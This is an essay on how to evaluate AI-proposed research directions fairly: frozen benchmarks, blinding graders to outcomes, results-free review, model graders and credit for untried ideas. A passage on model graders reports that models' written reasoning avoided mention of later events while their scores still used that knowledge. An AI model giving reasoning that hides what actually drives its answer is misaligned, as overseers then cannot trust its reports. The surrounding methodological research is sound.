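The surest way to keep the answers from leaking into a generator is to score its questions against research that nobody has done yet. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 questions about planetary atmospheres, 50 from each of four automatic generators, which drew on 9,133 papers published since 2015. Mao also published digital fingerprints of the files so anyone can check whether the questions have changed. The answer key will be papers published from January 2027 to December 2030, and nobody may search for them before 2031.

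No model that existed in August 2026 can have read those papers, and nobody could have reworded a question to suit them. The four and a half months between the freeze and the first eligible papers should also exclude some projects that were nearly finished at the freeze. Larger studies take longer than that, so the early part of the answer key will still include work begun before the freeze.

Waiting does not make uptake a better measure of quality. A question that needs a telescope planned for the 2030s will probably count as ignored, and readers will probably find some work relevant to a broad question. The labels also need to improve, or two readers in 2031 may disagree as much as Mao's readers did. Mao plans to develop clearer labels and, if they are ready in time, to report the results under both the old and new labels.

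If the questions are published, astronomers or AI systems looking for projects could find one on the list and work on it. That question would then score well because the test had publicised it, even if nobody would otherwise have thought to ask it.

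## Keeping graders from knowing the result

Mao's frozen questions keep later results away from the AI that wrote them. Human graders need similar protection, which is much easier to provide before a result exists than after everyone in the field has heard it. Jacobs (2019) uses the term "blind selection" for procedures that hide results from whoever makes a choice. The arrangements below are ordered from the most secure, where no result exists, to the least secure, where graders know the result and try to disregard it.

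### Grading before the test

The safest arrangement is to collect all the grades before anyone runs an experiment. Baig and colleagues' ratings of safety proposals were collected this way, so no result could have swayed them. A laboratory that wants others to trust such grades must also show that nobody changed them later. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, did this for the files of an experiment on AI agents by placing 74 of them, including the plan, test materials and analysis code, in a public archive and recording their digital fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain. The program would not start the experiment until it had verified both. A laboratory could archive and fingerprint a file of grades in the same way.

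A timestamp proves when a set of grades existed, but not that it was the only set. A laboratory could timestamp grades from ten panels and later publish only those from the panel whose grades best matched the results. To rule this out, it should announce the number of graders and proposals in advance and publish every grade.

Early grades can also influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. If a laboratory grades 100 proposals and tests only the top 20, it never finds out whether the graders were wrong about the other 80. The top 20 may also get better staff and more computing. The laboratory can guard against both problems by testing 20 of the others, chosen at random, and by hiding the grades from the people who run the tests.

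The main drawback of grading first is the wait for results. A small experiment may take less than an hour, but it takes years to see whether a direction changes a field, and by then newer models will have replaced the AI that proposed it. Grading first also doesn't work for old proposals, because nobody can go back to 2016 and collect grades for the attention-only model.

### Proposals with unpublished results

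A laboratory that can't wait can use proposals that somebody has already tested but whose results only the project team has seen. Wen and colleagues used 35 such ideas to check their forecasting model. The journal *Comparative Political Studies* applied a similar rule in 2015, when it invited authors to submit papers without their results. Authors who had already finished a study had to document that they had not posted or circulated the results anywhere a reviewer could find them, according to Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*

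Results are hard to keep secret in a small field, where people hear about them from colleagues and at conferences. Graders can also guess a result from whether it was published. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes an analysis of 221 social science studies, which found that researchers were much more likely to write up strong results than null ones. A grader who learns that a batch of old proposals never led to a publication can infer that many of them failed. Organisers can avoid giving this clue by using every proposal from one recent batch, including those whose results are about to appear.

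Such proposals are also scarce. AI developers hold many of the results, and a developer could choose to release a batch in which its model did well.

### Graders from other fields

When the results are public, organisers can look for graders who don't know them. A researcher from a neighbouring subfield may be able to follow a proposal without knowing how it turned out, which is why Hall and Myers picked graders who were not very familiar with James Snyder's work.

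Keeping graders from knowing the result does not work for famous directions. Almost anyone who can judge a translation model in 2026 has heard of the transformer. Organisers would have to choose obscure directions, and the grades for those may be a poor guide to how people judge famous ones.

Outsiders also know less, so their scores are probably noisier. Whether that matters more than hindsight depends on the number of graders. Suppose specialists who know the outcome all rate a successful proposal 0.6 points too high, and each also makes a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Outsiders don't have this bias, but their random errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The expected squared error of a panel's average is the square of the shared bias plus the variance of the random errors divided by the number of graders.

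| Graders per proposal | Specialists who know the outcome | Outsiders who do not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 + 2.25/5 = 0.81 | 6.25/5 = 1.25 |
| 11 | 0.36 + 2.25/11 = 0.56 | 6.25/11 = 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.36 + 2.25/20 = 0.47 | 6.25/20 = 0.31 |

Averaging reduces graders' random errors but not a bias they share, so on these invented figures outsiders do better only when there are more than 11 of them. Si and colleagues had four or five reviewers for each finished project, and Baig and colleagues had four for each set of proposals. With panels that small, specialists would be the better choice despite their hindsight bias. Outsiders may also share errors, such as being impressed by fashionable terms that would not impress a specialist.

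A briefing on the state of the field at the cutoff date could make up for some of the missing expertise. But anyone writing it today knows which facts turned out to matter and may give them more space. A review article published before the cutoff date is safer. Some graders will still recognise the direction, so organisers should ask them afterwards whether they did.

### Removing the results

Journals have tried two ways of keeping results from specialist reviewers. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the authors run the study, and the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are, if the authors follow the plan. In results-free review, the authors have already finished the study but submit the paper without its results and discussion.

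In a registered report, reviewers grade the proposal before the study is run, so its wording can't reveal a result. They can also suggest improvements while there is still time to make them. Button and colleagues reported in 2016 that more than 40 journals had adopted the format since *Cortex* pioneered it, but they warned that the extra review can delay the start of a study by several months.

Results-free review avoids that delay. The trial at *Comparative Political Studies* was open to both planned and finished studies. Findley and colleagues, who edited the special issue, received 19 submissions. They rejected eight without review, one was withdrawn, and ten went to reviewers. Three of those ten were eventually published. Of the reviewers invited, 37% declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%. Findley and colleagues found that reviewers paid much more attention to the theory and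 to whether the study could test it. The journal's regular editors thought the reviews were better than average.

Reviewers who couldn't see the results had trouble deciding whether a study would be worth publishing if it found no effect. A null result can mean that the theory is wrong or that the study was too weak to detect anything, and they had to judge in advance which it would mean. People who grade AI proposals should also ask what a null result would show, because a good experiment teaches something even if the method fails, but graders who know that the method worked have no need to ask.

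*BMC Psychology* ran a longer pilot. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, gives early figures, with authors agreeing to take part for 14 of the first 50 submissions (28%). A first decision took 46 days on average, against 82 for ordinary submissions, though only six of the 14 papers had received one by then. *BMC Psychology* ended the pilot in 2020 and no longer offers results-free review.

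Neither pilot shows whether hiding the results made reviewers fairer. Findley and colleagues point out that nobody reviewed the same papers in the ordinary way, and authors at *BMC Psychology* chose whether to join. Experiments such as the one by Emerson and colleagues provide better evidence, because identical methods received different scores depending on the results. If seeing results distorts the scores, hiding them should help, provided that the rest of the text does not reveal them.

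### Results that show through the wording

A proposal reconstructed from a finished paper may still contain traces of the result. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built *SoundnessBench*, a test of whether language models can recognise unsound research plans. They reconstructed proposals from 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026.

Ho and colleagues used a language model to extract a proposal from each paper, consisting of its hypothesis and experiment plan. They told the model to leave out results and measured performance and to keep close to the paper's wording. They banned phrases such as "we show" and "outperforms" but allowed "we propose" and "we hypothesize". A second model split each proposal into separate claims, and a third compared every claim with passages from the paper. The researchers kept a proposal if the paper supported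 at least 70% of its claims.

This check catches claims that the first model invented, but not leaked results. A sentence copied from the authors' conclusions would pass, because the paper supports it. Staying close to the authors' wording makes a proposal more faithful, but also preserves whatever confidence the authors gained from seeing their results.

The two sample proposals that Ho and colleagues print suggest how this can happen. One comes from a paper that reviewers rated highly, and it hypothesises that a new mathematical framework "can determine" certain properties of a statistical model. The other comes from a poorly rated paper. It predicts firmly that a new component will produce more individualised representations, but calls the component only "potentially less prone to overfitting". The first may sound more consistently confident just because of its subject, since mathematicians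 can often prove a claim before running any experiment.

The lists of limitations reveal more about the results. The highly rated proposal describes "establishing" those properties as a critical step, which suggests that the authors did establish them. According to the poorly rated one, accuracy may be good on some datasets and worse on others, which reads like a description of what happened. Graders in the study saw only the hypotheses and experiment plans, but anyone who reuses the full proposals should delete the limitations.

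Ho and colleagues checked whether models recognised the papers. Masking the names of methods changed the models' overall verdicts by only about one percentage point. In a second check, models whose training had ended before the 2026 papers were submitted approved 77% of the unsound proposals from that year, compared with 74% of those in the full set. Neither check tests whether clues in the wording affected the verdicts.

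As a further check, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing any results, with one researcher per proposal. Going by the percentages that Ho and colleagues report, these researchers agreed with the original reviewers on 260 of the 327. Most of the disagreements were rejections. The researchers rejected 50 of the 119 proposals whose papers had scored well for soundness (42%) and accepted 17 of the 208 whose papers had scored badly (8%).

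The original reviewers had read the full papers, so good results may have raised their soundness scores. They had also seen methodological details that the proposals left out. The twelve researchers may also have been stricter than the original reviewers.

Registered reports would allow a more direct test for leakage, because each one has a plan written before the study and a paper written after it. Researchers could reconstruct a proposal from the paper, then ask one group to guess the result from the reconstruction and another group to guess it from the original plan. If the first group guessed better, the reconstruction would be leaking information.

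### Asking graders to disregard what they know

When graders already know the outcome, organisers can only ask them to think about it differently. Telling them to ignore it does little, as Fischhoff found with students. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites further research in which people failed to simulate ignorance even when they had an incentive to do it well.

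Asking graders to argue for a different outcome can work better, but the number of arguments matters. In the two studies in *When debiasing backfires*, people listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten showed more bias than usual. Thinking of ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other outcomes had been unlikely.

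*Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports the same effect and also the reverse, in which people who listed many reasons for the actual outcome came to think it less likely. Contracting the brow muscles, as people do when they concentrate, had effects similar to listing many reasons.

A grading form should therefore ask for two reasons why a successful direction might have failed, rather than as many as the grader can think of. Two may not be the right number for specialists, who might easily think of ten objections to replacing recurrence with attention. These studies measured how likely an outcome seemed, so they don't show whether listing reasons makes ratings of a proposal's quality fairer.

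Another option is to give graders the odds, which worked best in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on negligence. A laboratory that collected estimates of the odds before the test could show graders the average.

### Hiding who wrote the proposal

Studies that compare human and AI proposals often hide who wrote them, but this does not hide the outcome. A grader may know that a direction failed without knowing that an AI proposed it, or the reverse.

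Authorship is hard to conceal completely. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues), a human researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a one-page plan for the same eight projects. All 32 plans followed one template, and ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human ones. Four human reviewers still correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human plans. They looked for clues such as round-number timelines in the AI plans, and citations and local jargon in the human ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 identified all 32 correctly.

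The human reviewers gave AI and human plans almost identical average scores (3.51 and 3.52 out of 5), but both models scored the AI plans about one point higher. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the models favoured AI authorship itself or the style and content that come with it. Either way, a laboratory that used a model to compare human and AI proposals could get a misleading answer even if no outcomes were known.

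A study may need to hide both who wrote a proposal and how the project turned out, because each is a clue to the other. Graders who recognise an AI's writing style may expect the project to fail if they have read that AI ideas did worse than expected when researchers carried them out. Those who learn that a project failed may suspect that an AI proposed it. If all the proposals in a study come from AI, though, authorship can't explain why graders who heard different outcomes gave different scores. Organisers then only need to tell every group the same thing about who wrote the proposals.

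### Model graders

An AI model used as a grader can get the outcome from its prompt or from its weights, the numbers set in training that store what it has learned. Organisers can remove the outcome from the prompt but not from the weights.

Even when information is in the prompt, telling a model to ignore it works less well than deleting it. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each model's answers moved from the ones it gave when the text did not mention race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. It rose to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was told to answer as if it didn't know them. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern. The instructions did, however, reduce some of the average differences between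 groups.

Christian and Mazor then let each model send an edited version of the question to a fresh copy of itself, which could see nothing else. If the editing is thorough, the copy has no access to the deleted details, but the models did not always edit well. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in about a third of the questions it passed on. A laboratory would do better to remove outcomes itself and start a new session for each grading.

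This method works because the race of an invented loan applicant appears only in the prompt. But a current model learned about the transformer's success in training. A fresh copy has the same weights, so editing the prompt can't remove what the model learned about events after 2016.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether an instruction could stop models from using this kind of knowledge. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Of these questions, 201 were settled before any model's training ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training had ended. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets. It closed only 48% of the gap in average squared error between the two sets. Human forecasters, who made their predictions when each question opened,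 found the two sets about equally hard.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, a model's knowledge of outcomes would be hardest to suppress for the most famous research directions.

Reading a model's reasoning would not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length avoided any detectable reference to later events in 98.8% of their written reasoning, but when asked to reason before answering, they had a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067). A model grader could therefore convincingly describe how things looked in 2016 and still give a score influenced by what happened afterwards.

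Knowing an outcome does not always inflate models' estimates of how likely it was, as it does people's. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely a particular outcome was in each of 90 everyday situations. When told that the outcome had happened and asked to ignore that fact, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two effort settings) rated it as less likely than they had without that information. The average drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and setting.

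The models may have overcorrected, though Jhang had planned to test for the usual bias and does not identify a cause. Leaving out the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Claude's estimates by 3.9 points and Gemini's, at its higher effort setting, by 0.9. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one did not reliably help. For Gemini at that setting, it shifted the effect of learning the outcome by 4.5 points towards ordinary hindsight bias. The situations were not research proposals, and the models may have seen them in training. But if a model overcorrected similarly when grading research, it would grade the directions that succeeded too low.

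Outcomes can also affect a model's later choices. In Nakayashiki's experiment, an agent used the more reliable of two tools, but the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this failure, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh session picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Telling the model that wrote the lesson to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% rate to 7.5%. Nakayashiki also cites earlier work in which models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people. A laboratory should therefore test its own grader rather than assume the bias has a particular size or direction.

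The surest way to keep a result out of a model's weights is to train the model only on text from before the cutoff date. This is hard because web pages often change after the date they carry, and the examples that teach a model to follow instructions would also have to contain nothing from later. A model limited to text from 2016 and earlier would also have less to learn from, so it might judge research poorly even if it didn't know the outcome. Li and colleagues leave open whether deleting specific knowledge from a model's weights would work better than instructions. For now, it is more practical to use proposals whose results appeared after the model's training ended.

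Hiding the outcome does not make a model a good grader. Ho and colleagues tested 12 models without showing them any results, and the models still approved an average of 74% of the unsound proposals. With stricter instructions, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 36% of the sound ones.

### A randomised experiment

Researchers could measure how much knowing the outcome affects the grading of AI proposals by giving specialists the same proposals and varying only what they are told about the results. The experiment would use 20 AI-written proposals that a laboratory has tested but not published. Ten would have worked and ten failed, by a standard the laboratory set before testing. Each of 300 specialists would read and grade one proposal.

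| What graders learn | Ten proposals that worked | Ten proposals that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 50 graders | 50 graders |
| True outcome | 50 graders, told it succeeded | 50 graders, told it failed |
| False outcome | 50 graders, told it failed | 50 graders, told it succeeded |

One hundred graders would hear of a success, 100 would hear of a failure and 100 would hear nothing. Every proposal would have five graders in each group, so differences in quality between proposals would cancel out. Some of the reported outcomes would have to be false, because with only true ones, nobody could compare how hearing of a success and hearing of a failure affect grades for the same proposal.

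Each grader would see only one proposal because outcomes have less influence on people who can compare a success with a failure. A single sentence would state the outcome, such as "A team tested this method in 2026, and it beat the standard method by the required margin", or the same sentence with "did not beat". A fuller report would give graders other things to judge, as the finished papers did in the execution study. All 300 graders would be asked to rate the proposal as it stood before anyone tested it.

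They would then answer these questions:

- How good was the proposal when it was written, from 1 to 10?
- How likely was it to work, from 0 to 100%?
- How original was it compared with the literature at the time, from 1 to 10?
- What share of specialists would have expected it to work?
- What are its main weaknesses?
- Would you have paid for the test?

The main measure would be the average quality rating from graders told of a success minus the average from graders told of a failure. Comparing both groups with the graders told nothing would show how much success raises the ratings and how much failure lowers them. The likelihood question measures hindsight bias, so if the quality ratings shift while the likelihood estimates stay the same, outcome bias is the better explanation.

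Some difference in quality ratings between graders who know the result and those who don't could be fair, since the result may help a grader interpret the evidence in a proposal. To estimate how much difference is fair, the researchers could ask the uninformed graders how often strong and weak proposals of this kind succeed, then apply Bayes' rule to their answers. The originality ratings don't need this adjustment, because any consistent difference between the groups would be an error.

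A reasonable effect to plan for is d = 0.4, the size that the replication of Slovic and Fischhoff's study found for scientific results. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98 graders,

which is why the table has 100 per group. Recruiting 330 people would allow for some dropping out. If the true effect were only 0.2, each group would need about 392 graders.

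The number of proposals matters too, because outcomes may sway graders more on some proposals than on others, as Fischhoff found with historical events. If the true effect varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 with 300 graders would fall from about 80% to 72% with 20 proposals, and to 54% with five.

Researchers who show graders false outcomes should not invent data or let the ratings affect real funding. After the last rating, they should ask graders what outcome they remember and whether they doubted it. Asking earlier could suggest that the outcome should affect the ratings. They should then immediately explain the deception, give the true result, and let graders withdraw their answers. Graders would also need to keep the study confidential until it ended, because anyone who had heard about the false outcomes might not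 believe the outcome they were shown.

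## Giving credit to directions nobody pursued

That experiment would need proposals that somebody has tested. Most AI proposals are never tested, and the usual scoring rules count them as failures.

A direction that nobody pursued has no outcome, so its entry in a table of results should be blank. Many scoring rules assign it a zero instead, as Jiang's backtest does for any idea that no later paper resembles. An idea can receive that zero for four different reasons.

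| Case | What happened | What it implies about the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tried and failed | Someone ran a sound test and the idea did not work, perhaps without publishing the result | Some evidence against it, though good bets often fail too |
| Tried too early | The idea was workable, but the machines, data or materials it needed did not exist | Little evidence against the idea, though it may have been a poor use of resources at the time |
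| Never tried, for good reason | Researchers saw a flaw or had better uses for their time | It deserves a low grade because of the flaw, not because nobody tried it |
| Never tried, by accident | Nobody thought of it, a funder turned it down, or the field was busy elsewhere | Almost no evidence either way |

Only the last two are strictly directions nobody pursued, but searching later papers is often not enough to tell any of the four apart.

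When a grader doesn't know which case applies, the lack of follow-up is still weak evidence against the direction. Suppose researchers eventually pursue 70% of strong directions and 30% of weak ones, and a grader thinks a direction is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the grader then learns that nobody pursued it, their estimate of the chance that it was strong should fall from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 30%. The size of the drop depends on how reliably researchers in the field pursue good ideas.

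### Ideas that had to wait

Citation records show that recognition can come very late. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined more than 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which attract little notice for years and then a burst of citations. Their measure starts with a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual count, and divide it by that count (or by 1 if there were no citations). The sum of these figures is the beauty coefficient:

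B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t and cₜ is the number of citations that year. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of 0. One that gets no citations until year 10 and then gets 20 has a B of 90. If the 20 citations come in year 50 instead, B is 490.

Most papers have low values, but Ke and colleagues found no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson took over a century. The top cases in physics include a well-known paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, so even famous papers can lack early attention. Late recognition often came from a different discipline, so a backtest limited to one field would miss it.

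Unusual work seems especially likely to be recognized late. Jian Wang and colleagues found that novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. According to Social Science Space, moderately novel papers stood out only after at least nine years, whereas Jiang's backtest allowed 30 months.

Waiting longer would not recover everything, though. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) recounts van Raan's earlier finding that the longer a deeply neglected paper has slept, the more rapidly its chance of ever waking falls. Citation records also include only published ideas, so they can show that good work sometimes waits for decades, but not how many good proposals nobody ever carried out.

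Some ideas are delayed because the hardware they need doesn't exist yet. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) takes its name from cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered several of its principles a century later.

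Neural networks had a similar delay. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to train them, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 most of the other components existed too, but the field took about three more decades to widely accept deep networks. These networks need large matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handled poorly and graphics chips designed for video games turned out to handle well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

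A grader in 1995 who judged neural network proposals by their results would have given low marks to a direction that later transformed the field. But some low marks might have been fair, because how good a proposal is when it's made depends on the resources it would need. A plan to train a very deep network on the computers of 1980 was a poor bet, even though the idea was good. A grading form should therefore have separate questions for whether the idea was sound and whether it was worth trying at the time.

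Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, may be a recent example. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most researchers use. The attention-only model of 2016, by contrast, happened to suit chips that do many calculations at once, so its success is even weaker evidence against proposal B, the external-memory model.

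### Novel proposals and their reviewers

A good direction can also go unpursued because reviewers rejected it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) cite evidence that authors drop between a third and a half of rejected projects. They also ran a grant competition at an American medical school, in which 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals drawn at random from 150. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

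A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. The analysis covered 689 of the 2,130 scores and controlled for the proposal's topic, the applicant's publication record and each evaluator's strictness. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point out of ten lower than those whose work was furthest from it, apparently because they saw more of its problems.

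The low scores for very novel proposals may have been right, since Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that such proposals have worse prospects on average. They argue that if evaluators had been responding to true quality, their scores for novel proposals would have varied more than usual, because novel work ranges from useless to excellent. The scores did not vary more. This supports bias as the explanation, but the argument holds only if evaluators could tell the excellent proposals from the useless ones.

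*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes similar penalties for risky research at the European Research Council and for novel scientists in a Swiss funding programme. For finished papers, by contrast, the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) reports that more novel work was more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. It covers about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 biology and physics journals.

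The two findings are compatible. A novel proposal might not work, whereas a novel manuscript usually reports something that did. Researchers whose novel projects failed may never have submitted a manuscript. A grader who looks only at published papers could therefore conclude that scientists welcome unusual ideas, and miss the ones that reviewers rejected as proposals.

### Whether somebody would have found them anyway

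Philosophers disagree about whether science could have reached different results. Kinzel's *State of the field* traces the explicit debate to Ian Hacking, who asked whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have to reach roughly the same results. Inevitabilists think it would. The physicist Steven Weinberg, for example, holds that reality leads physicists to one final theory wherever they start. Contingentists disagree, and Andrew Pickering argues that physicists could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks.

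Inevitabilists demand that contingentists, who think science could have gone differently, produce an alternative science that works as well. Hacking called this demand "put up or shut up". Aylward (2019), in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, replies that it wrongly makes inevitability the default and leaves contingentists to prove their case. Many successful theories of the past turned out to be wrong, and scientists often failed to think of the better alternative. Aylward also points out that the available data may favour the dominant theory because scientists collected them while working within it.

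Kidd (2015) calls inevitabilism a failure of humility. Aylward rejects any general answer and wants separate arguments about particular fields and theories. Historical evidence may not settle the matter because, as Kinzel explains, each side can reject what the other collects. For example, backpropagation was invented three times, which suggests that a good method tends to be rediscovered but also shows how long one can go unused.

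For grading, the dispute matters mainly because it affects what graders should infer when a direction has gone unpursued for a long time. A strong inevitabilist could say that if the external-memory proposal had been good, researchers would have returned to it by now or eventually will. A contingentist would expect some good directions to remain unused however long anyone waits. But most of this debate concerns theories. As Aylward notes, someone who thinks that any successful science must discover electrons can still accept that scientists might have used different methods. Research directions are largely proposed methods, so graders don't have to settle whether successful science must reach the same theories. They can also meet the demand to "put up" on a small scale, by testing a direction that nobody tried.

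### Reporting a range instead of a zero

The easiest remedy is to leave unmatched ideas unscored and calculate how much they could change the result. Jiang's average scores of 0.297 and 0.119 for the two systems count unmatched ideas as zero. These make up 19 of the first system's 100 ideas and 58 of the second's. If they all deserved the maximum score of 1, the averages would be 0.297 + 0.19 = 0.487 and 0.119 + 0.58 = 0.699. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell which system had the better ideas without some assumption about the missing scores.

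A modest assumption helps a lot. Suppose the unmatched ideas deserve the same average score x in both systems. The second system would then catch up only if

0.119 + 0.58x = 0.297 + 0.19x, which gives x = 0.46.

The matched ideas averaged only about 0.37 and 0.28, so the first system stays ahead unless the ideas nobody pursued were better than the matched ones. Reporting this break-even point would let readers judge how plausible that is.

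### Testing a random sample

Testing some of the unmatched ideas gives a firmer answer. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 of the second system's 58 unmatched ideas, chosen at random, and finds four worthwhile by a standard it set beforehand. The best estimate is then that the backtest missed about 12 worthwhile ideas among the 58 (58 × 4/20 = 11.6).

The exact 95% range is 5 to 22. If only four of the 58 ideas were worthwhile, the chance that all four would land in the sample would be about 1.1%, so four is too low. If 23 were worthwhile, the chance of finding four or fewer would be about 2.4%, so 23 is too high. Testing 40 ideas and finding eight worthwhile would give the same estimate with a narrower range of 8 to 16.

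Random selection is essential. If staff had picked the 20 ideas they liked best, the four successes would be weak evidence about the other 38, and the laboratory could conclude only that between 4 and 42 of the 58 were worthwhile.

A laboratory can still concentrate on promising ideas if every idea has a known chance of selection. Suppose it tests half of the 18 most promising ideas and a quarter of the other 40. Each success in the first group counts as two, and each in the second as four. If three of the nine ideas tested from the first group and one of the ten from the second succeed, the estimate is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10 worthwhile ideas.

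The laboratory should also test some of the 42 matched ideas in the same way. A match shows only that somebody published similar work, which is an easier standard than passing an experiment. If four of 20 matched ideas also passed, matching would not have helped predict which ideas work.

Tests can be wrong too, especially when someone runs them badly. Suppose a good idea passes 60% of the time and a weak one passes 5% of the time by luck. A pass rate of 20% then implies that (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 27% of the ideas were good, or about 16 of the 58 instead of 12. An idea with a 27% chance of being good would still have a 14% chance after failing one such test, and about a 6% chance after failing a second, independent one.

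### Forecasts that reward honesty

Experts can provisionally grade untested ideas by forecasting their test results. Each expert reads a proposal without knowing any outcome and estimates the chance that it would pass a specified test. The laboratory then tests a random sample of the ideas and scores the forecasts for those. The experts don't know which ideas the laboratory will test, so they have reason to take every forecast seriously.

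The scoring rule should be proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, but absolute error (the size of the gap between forecast and result) is not. The table shows the average penalty an expert should expect under each rule if they believe an idea has a 30% chance of passing.

| Forecast the expert reports | Average squared error | Average plain error |
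|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, the lowest in its column. Reporting p while believing q adds exactly (p − q)² to the expected penalty, so any exaggeration raises it. Under the plain rule, the expert does best by reporting 0%. That would badly hurt unusual ideas, because experts would report 0% for everything they thought had less than an even chance, including ideas worth trying even though they will probably fail.

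The forecasts can also improve the estimate for the whole batch. Suppose experts gave the 58 ideas an average chance of 30%, and gave the 20 in the sample an average of 32%. Four of the 20 passed, or 20%, so the experts were 12 points too optimistic. Subtracting this from 30% leaves 18%, or about 10 worthwhile ideas in the batch. The estimate falls from 12 ideas to 10 because the experts rated the sampled ideas slightly more promising than the rest.

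How much this correction helps depends on how well the experts' forecasts predict results. If forecasts and results correlate at r, the margin of error shrinks at best by a factor of √(1 − r²). At 0.17, the figure the 2025 execution study found for AI ideas, the margin would be only 1.5% narrower. At 0.6, it would be 20% narrower. For now, running more tests would probably help more than collecting more forecasts.

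### What rejected research would have yielded

Research funders face the same problem, because they usually see results only from the work they paid for. Lotteries can partly solve it by letting funders compare applicants who won money with those who lost. At the British Academy, reviewers check which small-grant applications are good enough, and a random draw decides which of those get money. The Academy has extended this trial to 2028 to study longer-term research outcomes, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25*. New Zealand's Health Research Council began a similar scheme in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used it as a randomised experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years.

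With groups of equal size, a comparison of 88 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if Cohen's d was about 0.6 or more. The comparison also measures how the money affected the researchers, who might have pursued the losing idea anyway or won with one idea and then worked on another. Because the draw included only applications that passed review, it provides no information about those that failed.

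Decisions close to the funding line are another source. When reviewers' scores are noisy, proposals just above and just below the line differ partly by luck. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. Economic stimulus money once let an American health institute fund 165 grants below its usual line. Their citation impact per dollar did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants above the line, though this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

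Such comparisons cover only proposals that nearly won funding. The most novel proposals may have scored far below the cutoff, so a funder that wants to learn how those turn out needs to give every proposal it would otherwise reject some chance of funding.

Wang's own study compared ways of choosing among rejected work, using the later citations of 10,625 submissions that the ICLR conference had rejected. One was a "golden ticket", which lets a single enthusiastic reviewer rescue a submission that the rest of the panel dislikes. Choosing submissions with unusually strong support from one reviewer did about as well as a lottery. Choosing those with the best average scores beat the golden-ticket approach by 7.75 citation percentile points.

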